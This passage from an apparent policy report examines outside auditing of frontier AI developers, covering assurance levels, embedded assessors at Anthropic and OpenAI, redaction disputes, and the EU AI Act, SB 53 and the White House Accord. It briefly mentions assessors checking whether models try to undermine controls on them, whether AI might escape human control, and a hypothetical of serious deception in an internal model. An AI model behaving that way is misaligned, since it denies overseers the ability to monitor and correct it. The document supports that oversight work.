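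The objection is strong against treating a proof as a guarantee of safety, but much weaker against using attestations at all. An attestation still prevents a developer from inventing a score, backdating a threshold or quietly replacing the tested file. Some of the loopholes have technical fixes. Secret questions make it harder to train for the test, and if secure hardware signed each answer with the model's hash, a customer could check that the answer came from the tested model. People still have to judge whether the test was the right one, because a signature can't show that. Paris and colleagues themselves want a mix of technical and non-technical processes, which suggests using attestations as evidence for an auditor.

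### How much assurance an auditor can give

Outside auditors can look at evidence that a company won't publish, but how reliable their opinion is depends on what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for advanced AI |
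| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted and examine more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Stating the level on the badge would be more informative than the word "audited". Readers who saw AAL-1 would know that a company determined to mislead its auditor might well succeed. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since developers may change a model within days of an audit.

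Several of the paper's other proposals address the leniency of paid certifiers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose one for its leniency, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to benefit from greater demand for outside assessments, but the proposals would also put new restrictions on those organisations.

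The levels measure confidence in a finding and don't determine what the company does about it. A developer could obtain an AAL-2 audit, receive a damning report and release the model the next day. It could then truthfully advertise that it had been through an AAL-2 audit, just as a company with an adverse SOC 2 opinion can say that it has a SOC 2 report.

Auditors also need clear standards and claims to check. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules, but AI developers seldom make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra considers outside evaluators valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. If auditors have to rely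 on their own judgment, other researchers need to see the evidence to challenge that judgment, but companies often want to keep the evidence private.

### METR inside Anthropic

Late in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies, where they can examine models long before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors inside a company can also check whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

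Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had received "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

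METR's first assessment, published on 5 November, shows how much readers can learn from such an arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

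METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence could have helped other developers speed up their work. The right to redact was broader than the categories announced in October, perhaps because METR had started the assessment in August.

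The notice about redactions is still useful. At the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reader who compares the two notices knows that accepting the November assessment means relying more on METR's judgment and less on published evidence.

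METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which differed, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, but it sounded much more certain than the private wording.

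In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement almost four months after that date.

Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a meaningful check at all because it had too few staff, some of them had close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome finding is a fairly good answer to doubts about its independence, but it doesn't address the point about authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside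 large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order the bank to change what it does.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" for independent evaluators that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier.

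| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
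| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Problems in training runs | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

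Employees often know where the problems are, so this restriction matters. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as noting that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

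The four assessors also differ in independence. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a whole but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work for OpenAI. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

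Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about the limits of the six-week project. It describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results for such models, which could seriously mislead readers. If it found nothing alarming in two released models but serious deception in an internal one, its public report would cover only the two good results. Transluce has disclosed this rule in advance, so a careful reader will know that the report can't be evidence about OpenAI's internal models, but someone who sees only a headline won't.

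The full findings, including anything Transluce can't publish, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. An assessor who finds a serious fault can therefore warn people who can delay a release, even if the public never hears about the fault.

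No assessor at either company is known to have the power to stop a release on its own. There are reasonable arguments against giving assessors that power. A team of six may be wrong, it isn't accountable to voters, and a company might share much less with people who could block its products. But a company could make the assessor's verdict binding and still keep the final decision. For example, it could promise to hold any release for 14 days if the assessor objects in writing, unless a named executive signs a public override. If the objection turned out to be mistaken, the delay would usually do little harm. If the company had to release an urgent security fix, the executive could sign the same day.

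### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in voluntarily and can presumably stop doing so. A law can require a company to run a check, disclose information about it, or act on a failure. The table compares two laws with the voluntary White House Accord. All three concern large AI developers, so they would have little effect on a news site's badge.

| Measure | Run a check? | Disclose it? | Act on a failure? |
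|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Mainly to the regulator | Yes; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Companies describe and follow their own procedures | Yes, to the public | Only as a company's own framework requires |
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntarily | No public report among the announced deadlines | No |

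#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks across the Union to test those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers a remedy during talks, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever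 is higher.

These powers are much stronger than any embedded assessor's, but the Commission will often use them after the public already has the model. Developers don't need its approval before a release, and the Act sets no safety score that a model must reach. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, partly fills this gap. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and commit to going ahead only if a model meets them. Breaking this decision rule could attract the regulator's attention.

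#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

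Like New York City's law on hiring software, SB 53 sets no minimum result. A company that writes "we will consider the test results before release" in its framework can still release a model that does terribly, but the same release would break the law if the company had written "we will not release a model that fails this test". SB 53 can therefore turn a voluntary promise into a binding one, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies may also change their frameworks if they publish any significant change and the reason for it within 30 days, so a company that expects to fail its own test could weaken the rule first.

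The law's ban on false statements is the provision most relevant to decorative checks. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that claimed its safety tests could block a release, while its managers had agreed to ignore them, would be taking a legal risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes but may also make vague claims hard to challenge.

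Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the fine alone may not deter a company with a valuable product to launch. Protection for employees who report dangers may matter more, because employees are most likely to know that a failed test changed nothing. For badges that SB 53 does not cover, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against deceptive claims, as it did with TRUSTe and accessiBe.

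#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its goals.

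By 31 December, each company is due to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as "nonbinding". Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline.

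The deadlines may still be useful. They apply to some companies that have announced much less outside scrutiny than Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that has signed an agreement with the president may not want to be the only one without an auditor in January. But the December deadline covers only hiring an auditor, not how much the auditor can see or what happens after a bad report. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and one of them lasts six weeks and doesn't allow public reporting on internal models. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a warning about its next model in February, release the model anyway and still meet every deadline.
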